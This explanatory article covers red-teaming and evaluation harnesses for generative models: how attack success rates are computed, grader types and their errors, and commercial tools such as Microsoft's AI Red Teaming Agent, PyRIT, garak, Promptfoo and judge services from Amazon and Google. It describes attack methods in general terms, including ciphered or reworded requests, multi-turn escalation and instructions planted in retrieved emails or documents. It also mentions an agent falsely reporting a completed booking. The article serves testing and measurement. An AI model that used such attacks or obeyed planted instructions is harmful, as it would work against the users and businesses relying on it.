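# Red-teaming and evaluation tools for generative models, and the limits of automated grading

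## What are red-teaming and evaluation, and what does a harness do?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and coding tools on them, and test these products before release. In red-teaming, the tester plays an attacker and looks for requests that make the system produce something harmful, private or forbidden. Evaluation measures how well a system does a job, such as answering customers' questions or repairing a program. Software can do most of the work in both by sending the requests, grading the responses and reporting a score, for instance that 4% of attacks succeeded or that the system completed 71% of its tasks. The score is only as reliable as the grading, and another language model often does the grading.

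Sources define "red-teaming" and "evaluation" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats "evaluation" as an umbrella term that can include red-teaming. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, because red-teaming is dynamic and adversarial. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes red-teaming from its scope. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Automation has somewhat blurred the distinction between red-teaming and benchmarks. A tool that sends the same stored list of attacks to every model uses adversarial prompts but works much like a benchmark.

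### From war games to percentages

By the 1960s the US military was using the name "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for those who represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security adopted the idea, and there a red team simulates a break-in to find flaws in digital defences (Alvarado Garcia, Wan et al., *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

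A security red team reports specific ways to break into a system. Much early red-teaming of language models similarly aimed to find specific failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) defines red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them, which requires good examples of those outputs more than a measure of how often they occur.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another. They gave the attacking model the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone", and had it continue until it had produced half a million distinct questions. A large chatbot answered them, and a smaller model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444 replies. The team then trained the attacker further by rewarding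 it for every offensive reply it provoked, and the share rose above 40%. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The chatbot was the same in both runs, so the percentage depended on the attacker as well as the chatbot, which is easy to forget when a report gives only the number.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in red-teaming from its traditional qualitative findings toward numerical comparisons of systems. Some red-teaming still serves to show, with a transcript, that a system can do a particular bad thing. Increasingly, though, people use it to calculate an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful, and then to claim that one system is safer than another. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming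 Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls the ASR a standard metric across the literature. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. That count covers published work, where new attack algorithms are a popular subject, so it probably overstates how far companies have moved away from manual testing.

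The software grew out of academic benchmarking. One early tool was the Language Model Evaluation Harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes its role as running any benchmark on any model reliably, without prescribing which benchmarks matter. From 2022, researchers added models that write the attacks. Hosted services, in which a cloud company runs the whole process for its customers, followed in 2024 and 2025. For example, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview of a service that combines the company's open-source attack toolkit with its existing safety graders.

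### One test item, from prompt to score

A harness is the software that feeds prompts or tasks to a system, collects the outputs, runs the graders and adds up the results. Someone has to decide what belongs in the test. For example, a bank testing its customer-service chatbot might include a prompt asking how to open an account in a dead relative's name. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They stress that such choices help determine what counts as harm before any model has answered.

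The harness takes the item from its list or has an attacking model write it. It may disguise the item, for instance by spelling the words backwards, before sending it to the target. The target is everything under test, which here means the model, the bank's standing instructions to it and any filters that block bad requests or replies. If a filter stops the request, that counts as a success for the target, because a real customer's request would have gone through the same filter.

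Whatever comes back is the output. The harness passes it to the grader, usually together with the prompt, and the grader returns a verdict. Perez and colleagues write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the target's output and $r(x, y)$ for the grader's decision. If $r$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, then over $n$ items with one attempt each

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i).$$

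An ordinary evaluation item goes through the same steps. The bank might ask its chatbot for the daily withdrawal limit and store the correct figure with the question. A verdict of 1 then means the answer was correct, so a high score is good, unlike a high ASR.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a harness may run each item several times, and the final score then depends on how it combines the results. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, the tool scores each response, reduces the repeated scores for one item to a single value, and then aggregates over all items. By default it keeps only the first repeat, but a user can choose the average, or the chance of at least one success in several tries. These measures can differ widely. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a system succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. Over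 three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

The ASR has the same ambiguity, because it can be a share of attempts or a share of attack goals. If a red team makes five attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds exactly once on four goals and never on the other six, the ASR is 8% by attempts and 40% by goals. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs usually describe goals, despite the name, and that the definitions are often ambiguous.

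A good harness also saves the model's outputs. UK AISI's *Scoring* describes how Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can postpone grading or grade stored logs again. A team can therefore run a different grader on the same outputs and see how much the score changes.

### The harness and the scaffold

A plain chatbot answers messages. An agent also runs commands, edits files or makes bookings, often over many steps. A language model cannot do these things by itself, so developers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a scaffold.

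Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the testing software an "evaluation harness". The names are similar, but the scaffold ships with the product and the testing software does not. The scaffold is therefore part of the target. A score for "an agent" is a score for a model and a scaffold working together, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different target.

Agents also give the grader more to look at. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass this attempt, so it has to query the database to catch the failure.

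### Four kinds of grader

A grader decides whether an output counts as a success, or how good it is. Automated graders come in four kinds, and many test suites combine several of them.

A rule-based grader looks for fixed words or patterns. Perez and colleagues describe a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. Another common rule searches for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Rules are fast, cheap to run and consistent. But they are brittle, because a rule like the second one wrongly counts an attack as successful when the target refuses in words the rule doesn't cover.

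A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. The 2022 experiment used one to detect offensive language. It was trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, and it used the preceding dialogue as context. The team found that classifiers without that context did poorly.

A judge is a language model that grades by following written instructions. For a customer-service agent that handles a refund, the instructions might be to check whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. No list of phrases could determine that, but a judge can assess it without anyone training a new classifier. However, a judge costs more to run than a rule and may give different verdicts on the same output.

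The fourth kind is the software test, which runs code and checks the result. If the task is to repair a login page that lets people in without a password, the test submits an empty password and checks that the page rejects it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already worked.

Software tests and rules need something definite to check, which most conversation lacks. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automated tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Testers can avoid it by using only multiple-choice questions, but then they learn little about how the system responds in conversation. They can also pay people to read the replies,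 or use a language model as a judge and accept its mistakes.

### Why companies automate, and what a wrong verdict does

The most obvious reason to automate grading is volume. At thirty seconds a reply, one person would need about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to grade the half-million replies in the 2022 experiment. That labour is expensive, especially where the grading needs a doctor or a chemist; Biderman and colleagues call trained expert judgement inherently non-scalable. A company that changes its product every week also wants the same test and the same standard each time. A panel of tired readers may not supply that, though an automated judge may not quite supply it either, because its verdicts vary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short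 of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every objective.

Microsoft's *New capabilities in Azure AI Foundry to build advanced agentic applications* cites a finding that more than half of businesses still evaluate AI by hand, and calls this unsustainable at scale. Microsoft sells the automated alternative, but its point about scale is sound. Even so, ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* reports that the company presents its attack toolkit as an aid to manual red-teaming, not a replacement.

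Automated graders raise false alarms and miss real failures, and Perez and colleagues warned about both from the start. They wrote that if a classifier raises many false alarms, testers should use it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They thought missed failures were worse, since nobody learns of them. Lowering the threshold for calling a text harmful catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

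Three measures describe these mistakes. Suppose a target gives 100 responses to a set of attacks, and people who read them all judge 20 to be harmful. A team checks its grader against these judgments, called human labels, though they are imperfect because people also err and disagree. In red-teaming, a harmful response counts as a success because the attack worked, and a harmless one counts as a failure. The grader flags 18 of the harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones.

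| | Grader flags it | Grader does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, by human label | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless, by human label | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that the grader counts as successes, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of counted successes that are real, here 18 of 26, or 69%.

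This grader's labels match the human readers' on 90 responses out of 100, but the harness will report an attack success rate of 26% when the real rate is 20%. The two missed cases lower the figure and the eight false alarms raise it. There are more false alarms than missed cases because the harmless responses outnumber the harmful ones four to one. The error matters little to a red team that only wants examples, because somebody reads the 26 flagged responses, discards the eight false alarms and has 18 real problems to fix. But a team that reports the percentage without reading the responses includes the false alarms in its result.

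## How does an automated red-teaming run work on an enterprise platform?

Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, is a cloud platform on which companies build applications and agents from a catalogue of models. Its AI Red Teaming Agent is, despite its name, a harness that combines attack methods from Microsoft's open-source toolkit, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), with Foundry's existing safety evaluators, which act as graders. Customers can start a run from Python code or, since November 2025, through web forms.

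### From risk category to attack

The customer names a target and picks the kinds of harm to test for. Microsoft's December 2025 documentation listed ten risk categories, the first four of which are in one row of the table here.

| Risk category | What the attack tries to provoke | Target | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm-related content (four categories) | Text of that kind | Models and agents | Customer's machine or cloud |
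| Protected materials | Copyrighted text such as song lyrics | Models and agents | Customer's machine or cloud |
| Code vulnerability | Computer code with security holes | Models and agents | Customer's machine or cloud |
| Ungrounded attributes | Unfounded guesses about a person's demographics or emotions | Models and agents | Customer's machine or cloud |
| Prohibited actions | Actions that the customer's policy forbids | Agents | Cloud |
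| Sensitive data leakage | Disclosure of financial, medical or personal data | Agents | Cloud |
| Task adherence | Missed goals, broken rules or skipped procedures | Agents | Cloud |

All ten work on text only. The older Foundry portal, which Microsoft was still documenting in June 2026, has just the four content categories. Two customers can therefore both report a clean scan even though one never tested for insecure code or leaked data.

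For each category, the service supplies seed prompts that ask directly for something harmful. Microsoft gives the example of asking how to loot a bank. Well-trained models refuse most requests this direct, so the service also sends disguised versions. The documentation lists 24 attack strategies from PyRIT. Most re-encode the text, for example as a cipher, Morse code or look-alike characters, in the hope that the model can still read it but its safeguards won't recognise it. Rewording keeps the text readable but changes how the question is framed. Some strategies spread the request over several turns, starting harmlessly and gradually escalating. Others plant instructions in an email or document that an agent will retrieve while answering a harmless question from the user.

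Fox (2025) explains in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* that a scan sends the plain questions as well as the disguised ones. This affects the score because Microsoft's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed, rather than the share of goals achieved. For example, a target might give in to ten of 20 seed prompts when they are reworded, and to nothing else. A scan that sends each seed plain and reworded makes 40 attacks, so the ASR is 25%. If the customer adds eight ciphers that the target cannot decode, the scan makes 200 attacks with the same ten successes, and the ASR drops to 5%. The target is no safer, so an ASR from this kind of scan means little without the list of strategies used.

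### Grading and the scorecard

The service pairs each attack with the target's reply and passes the pair to the safety evaluators. According to Microsoft, a fine-tuned language model both simulates the attacks and helps evaluate the replies, so the verdicts depend largely on a model's output. Microsoft warns that the verdicts can include false positives and recommends that people review the results before acting on them.

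The scorecard breaks the ASR down by risk category and by how complex the attack was. Fox describes an "easy" attack as a simple change to the text, such as encoding it. A "moderate" attack needs extra resources, typically another language model to reword the question, and a "difficult" one combines the two. When Microsoft (2025) launched the service in April, it also let users see each attack beside the model's reply, which they need in order to check the grader.

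Cloud runs make that check harder because the service removes the harmful inputs from the results, to spare developers and their non-technical colleagues from reading them. A reviewer then sees a reply without the request that prompted it. Sometimes the reply is enough, but a reviewer can't grade "Yes, that would work" without knowing the question.

Scans can also be very small. In *Task 01* of a Microsoft training exercise, developers run 20 attack prompts, five in each of four categories, and confirm that all of them fail. If one such attack in ten succeeded against a target, the target would still pass about 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Larger scans cost more because Microsoft bills customers for the grading.

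### The tests for agents

An agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, such as by deleting a customer's files when a stranger asks it to. Microsoft (2025) announced tests for such risks in November, covering the last three categories in the table. The tests grade the output of the agent's tools as well as the agent's own text. They run only in the cloud, where Microsoft can partly isolate the agent from real systems.

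The test for prohibited actions depends on a list that the customer has to approve. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, the customer points the service at an agent, including its tool descriptions, and the service drafts a list of things the agent should not do. The customer reviews, edits and confirms the list. The service then uses it to write attacks and, afterwards, to grade what the agent did. The service therefore neither tests for nor grades actions missing from the list, and the attack success rate (ASR) does not show that they were left out.

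The draft sorts actions into three levels. The agent must never perform prohibited actions, such as social scoring. High-risk actions, such as financial transactions, need a person's authorisation. Before irreversible actions, such as deleting files, the agent must explain the consequences and get confirmation. The second and third levels are harder to grade because the grader has to check whether the agent asked first, and a deleted file alone does not show that. Microsoft describes the list as illustrative, discourages customers from removing the default entries that come from regulation, and leaves customers responsible for legal compliance.

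To test for leaks, the service gives the agent mock tools filled with synthetic records, such as invented bank details, then asks for the data either openly or under a pretext. A rule-based grader searches the output for the formats of sensitive data and counts a match whether the agent retrieved the data or made it up. This makes sense if any plausible account number in a chat window is a problem, but it overstates how often real records leak. The grader may also miss a medical detail disclosed in an ordinary sentence, since it may not match any format.

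The task adherence category tests whether the agent achieved the user's goal, respected its rules and followed the right procedure. The grader returns a single pass or fail. Because the test includes ordinary requests as well as hostile ones, an agent can fail through incompetence alone. This makes the category closer to a quality evaluation than to an attack, and averaging its results with those of the other categories produces a number that is hard to interpret.

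The service can combine planted instructions with any of the three. It pairs a harmless user request with a mock email or document that contains an attack, and the grader checks whether the agent carried out the attack. Microsoft says the tests for leaks and prohibited actions are only in English and limited to a single exchange, although its sample code for prohibited actions specifies five turns.

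In December 2025 the service could test only agents hosted on Foundry, and only their calls to Azure's own tools. It did not support agents that operated a web browser or a computer, or that called functions the customer had written. According to the May 2026 documentation, cloud runs are still limited to models and agents on Microsoft's platform.

Much of this still seems to be in preview. Microsoft offers preview features without a service-level agreement and advises against relying on them for production workloads. The service entered public preview in April 2025 and the agent tests followed that November, but Microsoft does not appear to have announced a full release of either. In May 2026, the command that drafts the list of prohibited actions was still in a "beta" part of Microsoft's developer kit. The AI Wire's *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming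 Agent* (2026) reported a further public preview in July for models that run on a user's own device, though Azure still generates the attacks and grades the replies.

By November 2026, Microsoft was marketing the service as part of a package called Foundry Safety, which also includes filters, runtime controls and a compliance dashboard (Microsoft, *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, 2026). Some related tools are further along in their release. Brady's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) lists Foundry's evaluation of multi-turn conversations as fully released, while evaluators that grade against criteria written for a particular agent remain in preview.

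### PyRIT's loop and garak's batches

Foundry hides most of the process from its customers. Security teams that want to control it can use PyRIT directly. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks run in a loop. The team states an objective, such as getting the target to reveal a password. An attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and a grader decides whether the reply achieves the objective. If the verdict is "false", the attacking model writes another message based on the reply, up to a limit on the number of turns. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that a "true" verdict ends the attack at once.

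PyRIT's first graders were simple rules that checked for the password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Its developers later added judges, which also made mistakes, such as flagging replies that were merely off-topic. Microsoft has since tested the judges against human labels.

In a loop, such mistakes affect the course of the attack as well as the count. Suppose a judge returns "true" for 5% of harmless replies, and the target never gives in. An attack that consists of one message then has a 5% chance of registering as a success. An attack of up to five turns gives the judge five chances to make that mistake, and the probability of at least one false alarm is

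$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is not quite right because replies within one conversation resemble each other. Still, more turns mean more opportunities for a false alarm. A false alarm also ends the attack early, so if the judge wrongly returns "true" at the second turn, the run misses that the target would have complied at the fourth. Missing a successful attack matters less here than in a single-message test, because the attack continues and the target may well comply again.

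garak, an open-source tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is more like the scanners that check a web server for known security holes. It has a library of probes, each of which holds a set of prompts for one kind of attack. Every probe comes with one or more detectors, garak's name for graders, suited to what that attack is trying to produce. garak sends all of a probe's prompts, usually several times each, collects the outputs, runs the detectors over them and reports how often the target failed. A few probes adapt to the target's replies, but for most of them the prompts are fixed before the run begins.

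Pairing a probe with a detector works very well when the probe tries to make a model print a particular phrase, because the detector only has to search for that phrase. It works less well when the probe asks for harmful advice in general, because a detector that searches for refusal phrases cannot assess whether the advice was useful.

A fixed batch is easier to repeat than a loop, so it is better for comparing this month's version of a product with last month's. A loop is closer to what a persistent attacker does. The percentages from the two methods are not comparable, because PyRIT's loop naturally gives an attack success rate (ASR) by goals, while garak gives one by attempts. The same target could therefore look much worse under PyRIT.

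### One application, three models

Fox, a Microsoft developer, used the Foundry service in August 2025 to scan a sample shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor-equipment store. The assistant searches a product database and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Fox ran the scan with three different models. The ASR was 0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 2% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% with Hermes 3 3B, a small model described as "neutrally-aligned". All three models are now old, so the figures don't describe current products. They are still a useful illustration because Fox published enough detail to show how the scan produced them.

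The three targets differed in more than the model, so their scores don't compare the models alone. GPT-4o mini ran on Azure, which puts a content filter around every OpenAI model it hosts. The filter caught many of the attacks, and the assistant replied with a notice that the message had been flagged. The other two models ran without Azure's filter through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. GPT-4o mini's 0% therefore reflects both the model and the filter. Fox expected it to score 0% without the filter as well, because OpenAI had trained it heavily against toxic output. Fox may be right, but did not test this.

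The numbers are also small. The 12.5% for Hermes was seven successes in 56 attacks. If the Llama scan was the same size, its 2% was a single success. If the GPT-4o mini scan was also that size, its lack of successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Five of the seven successes against Hermes came from the 16 self-harm attacks, and none came from the 16 hate and unfairness attacks. The overall rate for Hermes also depended on the mix of difficulties, since 8% of easy attacks worked, compared with 12.5% of moderate ones and 19% of difficult ones. Fox had built the difficult attacks from the ingredients that had done best in earlier scans.

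One of the verdicts is doubtful. When asked how to make a gun from carbon fibre, the assistant recommended a satellite-navigation device, added that it was no use for making a gun, and advised against using the store's trekking poles. The grader counted this as a successful attack. Fox concedes that the reply does not really explain how to make the weapon, but notes that it tries fairly hard to answer. A shop might well agree with the grader, since it would not want its assistant to discuss the question at all, but someone worried about actual weapons would call the verdict a false alarm. If that reply was among the seven, reversing the verdict lowers the ASR from 12.5% to 10.7%.

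### Who owns the tools

Established software companies own a growing share of these tools. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compared ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms on November 9, using public facts without testing them. Microsoft owns PyRIT, NVIDIA owns garak, and the Chinese company Tencent owns a scanner called A.I.G. Among the commercial platforms, the security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026. CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026, but the deal had not yet closed. Companies are also still adding free tools, such as ASSERT, which Microsoft (2026) released in June. It turns a company's written policies into test scenarios for agents, including agents built outside Foundry.

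Promptfoo, which handles both ordinary evaluations and red-teaming, has the most GitHub stars of the open-source tools on the list. On March 9 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, whose web page *Securing the Future of AI* now describes it as part of OpenAI. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. In June OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own evaluation product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the planned shutdown date. OpenAI advises customers who switch to validate any grader they rebuild in Promptfoo, especially a judge, before relying on it.

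The purchase raises a question about Promptfoo's independence, because companies use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and often to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. TinyFish argued in a newsletter that neutrality had been the tool's main selling point, and said that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform.

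The original announcements come closest to a reply. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised continued support for "a diverse range of providers and models". The tool was still open source in November, and a new version had been released in late October. Because the code is public, a sceptical customer can read the attacks and grading instructions, and can copy the project if its direction changes. TinyFish argues that copying the code is much easier than replacing its 248 contributors. The promises also don't cover who chooses the default attacks and graders, and those choices can change a score even if the code stays open and competitors' models remain supported.

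Microsoft is in the same position as OpenAI. It sells models, the filter that protects them and the scan that measures the result. Fox's first suggestion for the weakest of the three models was to put Microsoft's filter in front of it. That is reasonable, and Fox would have scanned again to see whether it had worked, but the new scan would also have used Microsoft's attacks and grader. Customers who want a second opinion from outside the industry have fewer choices, including Inspect, from the UK government, and AgentDojo, a benchmark from the university ETH Zurich that tests agents against planted instructions.

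## How do platforms grade ordinary answers, and what biases do their judges have?

Most of a company's chatbot's work is ordinary, such as explaining refund rules, summarising documents and drafting emails, and the company wants to know how well the chatbot does it. Amazon and Google both sell services that grade such answers, mostly with judges. The two services turn an answer into a number in different ways, which affects what the number means.

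### Amazon Bedrock's fixed prompts

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that gives companies access to language models from several makers. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* describes an evaluation job in which the customer supplies a list of prompts, a "generator model" (the target) answers them, and an "evaluator model" (the judge) scores each answer and explains the score. Customers pick the judge from 21 models made by Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, which range from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, to GPT-5.5.

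Customers can also upload answers produced elsewhere, which Bedrock then only grades. This lets a company test a model that Amazon doesn't host, or its whole application, including the filters.

AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists eleven built-in metrics. Eight measure aspects of quality, such as correctness, completeness and helpfulness, and three measure harmfulness, stereotyping and refusal. Each metric has its own judge prompt, which AWS publishes in full.

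AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* includes the prompt that Bedrock uses to grade helpfulness. Suppose someone asks a bank's chatbot how to replace a lost card. Bedrock inserts the question and the chatbot's answer into the prompt, which lists factors for the judge to consider, including whether the answer solves the task, suits the audience, is as concise as possible and is witty where wit is welcome. The judge writes a justification and picks one of seven labels, from "not helpful at all" (0) to "above and beyond" (6). An answer labelled "very helpful" gets 5, which Bedrock converts to a scale from 0 to 1, presumably by dividing by 6 to get 0.83. The headline score is the average over all the prompts.

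Other metrics have fewer labels, so the same kind of verdict produces a different number.

| Metric | Number of labels | Second-best label | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3 | Partially correct | 0.50 |
| Logical coherence | 5 | Generally yes | 0.75 |
| Helpfulness | 7 | Very helpful | 0.83 |

A target that scores 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.75 for coherence is therefore not necessarily more helpful than coherent. The average also hides the spread. A score of 0.83 could mean that every answer was "very helpful", or that half were "above and beyond" and half only "somewhat helpful". Bedrock shows a histogram that distinguishes these cases. For harmfulness and stereotyping, a score of 1 is bad.

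Some of the published prompts favor evasive answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, which checks an answer against the supplied context, an evasive answer with no information is faithful by default. A purely evasive answer also gets a "Yes" for following instructions, and under a readability prompt it most likely has excellent readability. A chatbot that replied "I'm afraid I can't help with that" to every question could therefore get top marks on all three. It should score badly on helpfulness and completeness, so a company needs at least one of those metrics to detect that the chatbot isn't answering questions.

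The correctness score depends heavily on whether the customer supplies a reference answer. If there is one, the judge accepts any answer that agrees with it, even an untruthful one, so an error in the reference makes the score wrong. Without a reference, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 still tells the judge to compare the answer with "the reference response", an instruction apparently left over from the version with a reference. The judge then presumably relies on its existing knowledge, which is unlikely to include details such as one bank's withdrawal limits.

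The prompts also vary between judges and between kinds of job. The coherence prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku* is worded differently from the one for Opus 4.5, so switching judges also changes the instructions. For applications that retrieve documents before answering, AWS's coherence prompt for Opus 4.5 has three labels instead of five. Since April 2025, AWS customers have also been able to write their own judge prompts and rating scales (*Amazon Bedrock RAG and Model Evaluations now support custom metrics*, 2025).

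### Google's rubrics for each prompt

Google's Gen AI evaluation service can grade one answer at a time or compare two. In the older of its two programming interfaces, a judge scoring a single answer might rate its fluency from 1 ("inarticulate") to 5 ("fluent"). In a comparison, the judge chooses between a baseline answer and a candidate answer or declares a tie, according to Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service API*. Comparison suits a team deciding whether to replace one version of a product with another, but the better answer may still be bad.

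Google Cloud now recommends a different method called adaptive rubrics. For each prompt, a model first writes a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail tests that a good answer should pass. After the target answers, a judge checks the answer against each test and gives a reason for each verdict. The score is the share of tests passed.

In Google's example, the target model must write a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article about renewable energy. The service generates three tests: whether the answer summarises the article, whether it has exactly four sentences, and whether its tone is optimistic. The target writes three optimistic sentences and then a fourth about problems with the electricity grid. The judge passes the answer on the first two tests but fails it on tone, so it scores 66.7%.

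The reasons make this score much easier to check than a bare 4 out of 5. A reader can see that the verdict depends on one sentence and can disagree with the verdict, since an optimistic summary might reasonably mention a problem that the article reports. But the tests all count equally, so four cheerful sentences about football would fail the first test, pass the other two and also score 66.7%.

Google compares the rubrics to unit tests, which programmers use to check small pieces of code. The comparison is fair for counting sentences but less so for judging tone, which still depends on a language model's judgment. A model also writes the tests, so a new set could be easier or harder than the last. Google advises using the same generated tests to compare two targets.

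Some Google metrics use fixed criteria instead. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* describes a grounding metric that labels each sentence of an answer as supported by the source material, unsupported, contradicted by it, or not needing support. If any sentence is unsupported or contradicted, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support, which is always 1 in that case. The metric as described can therefore only return 0 or 1, despite its nominal range of 0 to 1. Longer answers are more likely to score 0 because they have more sentences that could fail. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer of four sentences scores 1 about 81% of the time ($0.95^4$), and an answer of twelve about 54% ($0.95^{12}$).

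Google's advice to developers gives some support to the move away from rating scales. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* warns that language models, like people, tend to cluster numeric scores in the middle or inflate them to be polite. It recommends labels such as pass and fail, which force a decision. These labels give less detail about how bad a failure was.

### When the default judge changes

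Google's documentation has named at least four default judges. An older version of Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* names Gemini 1.5 Pro, *Prompting for judge model customization* names Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the API reference names Gemini 2.5 Flash. The latest versions of most ready-made metrics use Gemini 3.5 Flash. The current version of *Evaluate a judge model* mentions only "a configured Gemini model" and describes how to compare a judge with human ratings, which customers must supply.

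A score depends on the judge as well as the answers, so a new judge can change it even when the product has not changed. Suppose the old judge passes 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers, and the new judge would pass only 72 of them. The company improves the chatbot just as the default judge changes, and the new judge passes 76 of the improved version's 100 answers. The dashboard shows a fall from 80% to 76%, although by the new judge's standard the product rose from 72% to 76%. The team can compare the two versions only if it kept the old answers and grades them again with the new judge.

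Google's ready-made metrics default to their latest versions, but customers can pin a metric to an earlier one. The latest versions run only where Gemini 3.5 Flash is available, and customers elsewhere have to pin the previous version. Two offices of one company in different locations could therefore report scores for the same metric that came from different judges.

The safety metric shows how much an update can change. An earlier version of the metrics page listed version 1 as the latest, and in that version a score of 1 meant safe. In version 3, a score of 1 means the answer broke at least one policy. If 98% of answers are safe by both standards, the average goes from 0.98 to 0.02. Version 3 also adds policies, including ones on violence and medical advice, and no longer lists personal information. Calls to the judge rise from 10 to 31 per answer.

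Google's full-release announcement, *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, argues that when the same scoring applies before and after launch, a change in a live agent's scores must come from the agent, not the grading. That holds only if the customer has pinned the judge. Bedrock customers choose the judge by name, so they are less likely to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

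### Order

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues reported this in 2023, and the problem persists in newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four judges then chose the better summary in every pair, once in each order. A judge that picks the first summary both times, or the second both times, has chosen a different summary each time, so at least one choice must be wrong. Researchers can therefore measure the bias without human labels.

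When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs with such a reversal ranged from 24% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The pairs were hard to judge because the summaries were nearly the same length and said much the same thing. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the choice when a judge finds little else to separate two answers. The rates are probably lower where one answer is plainly better, but two versions of the same chatbot may well be as similar as these summaries were.

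Smaller judge models can be less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of answer pairs, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did so on 76%.

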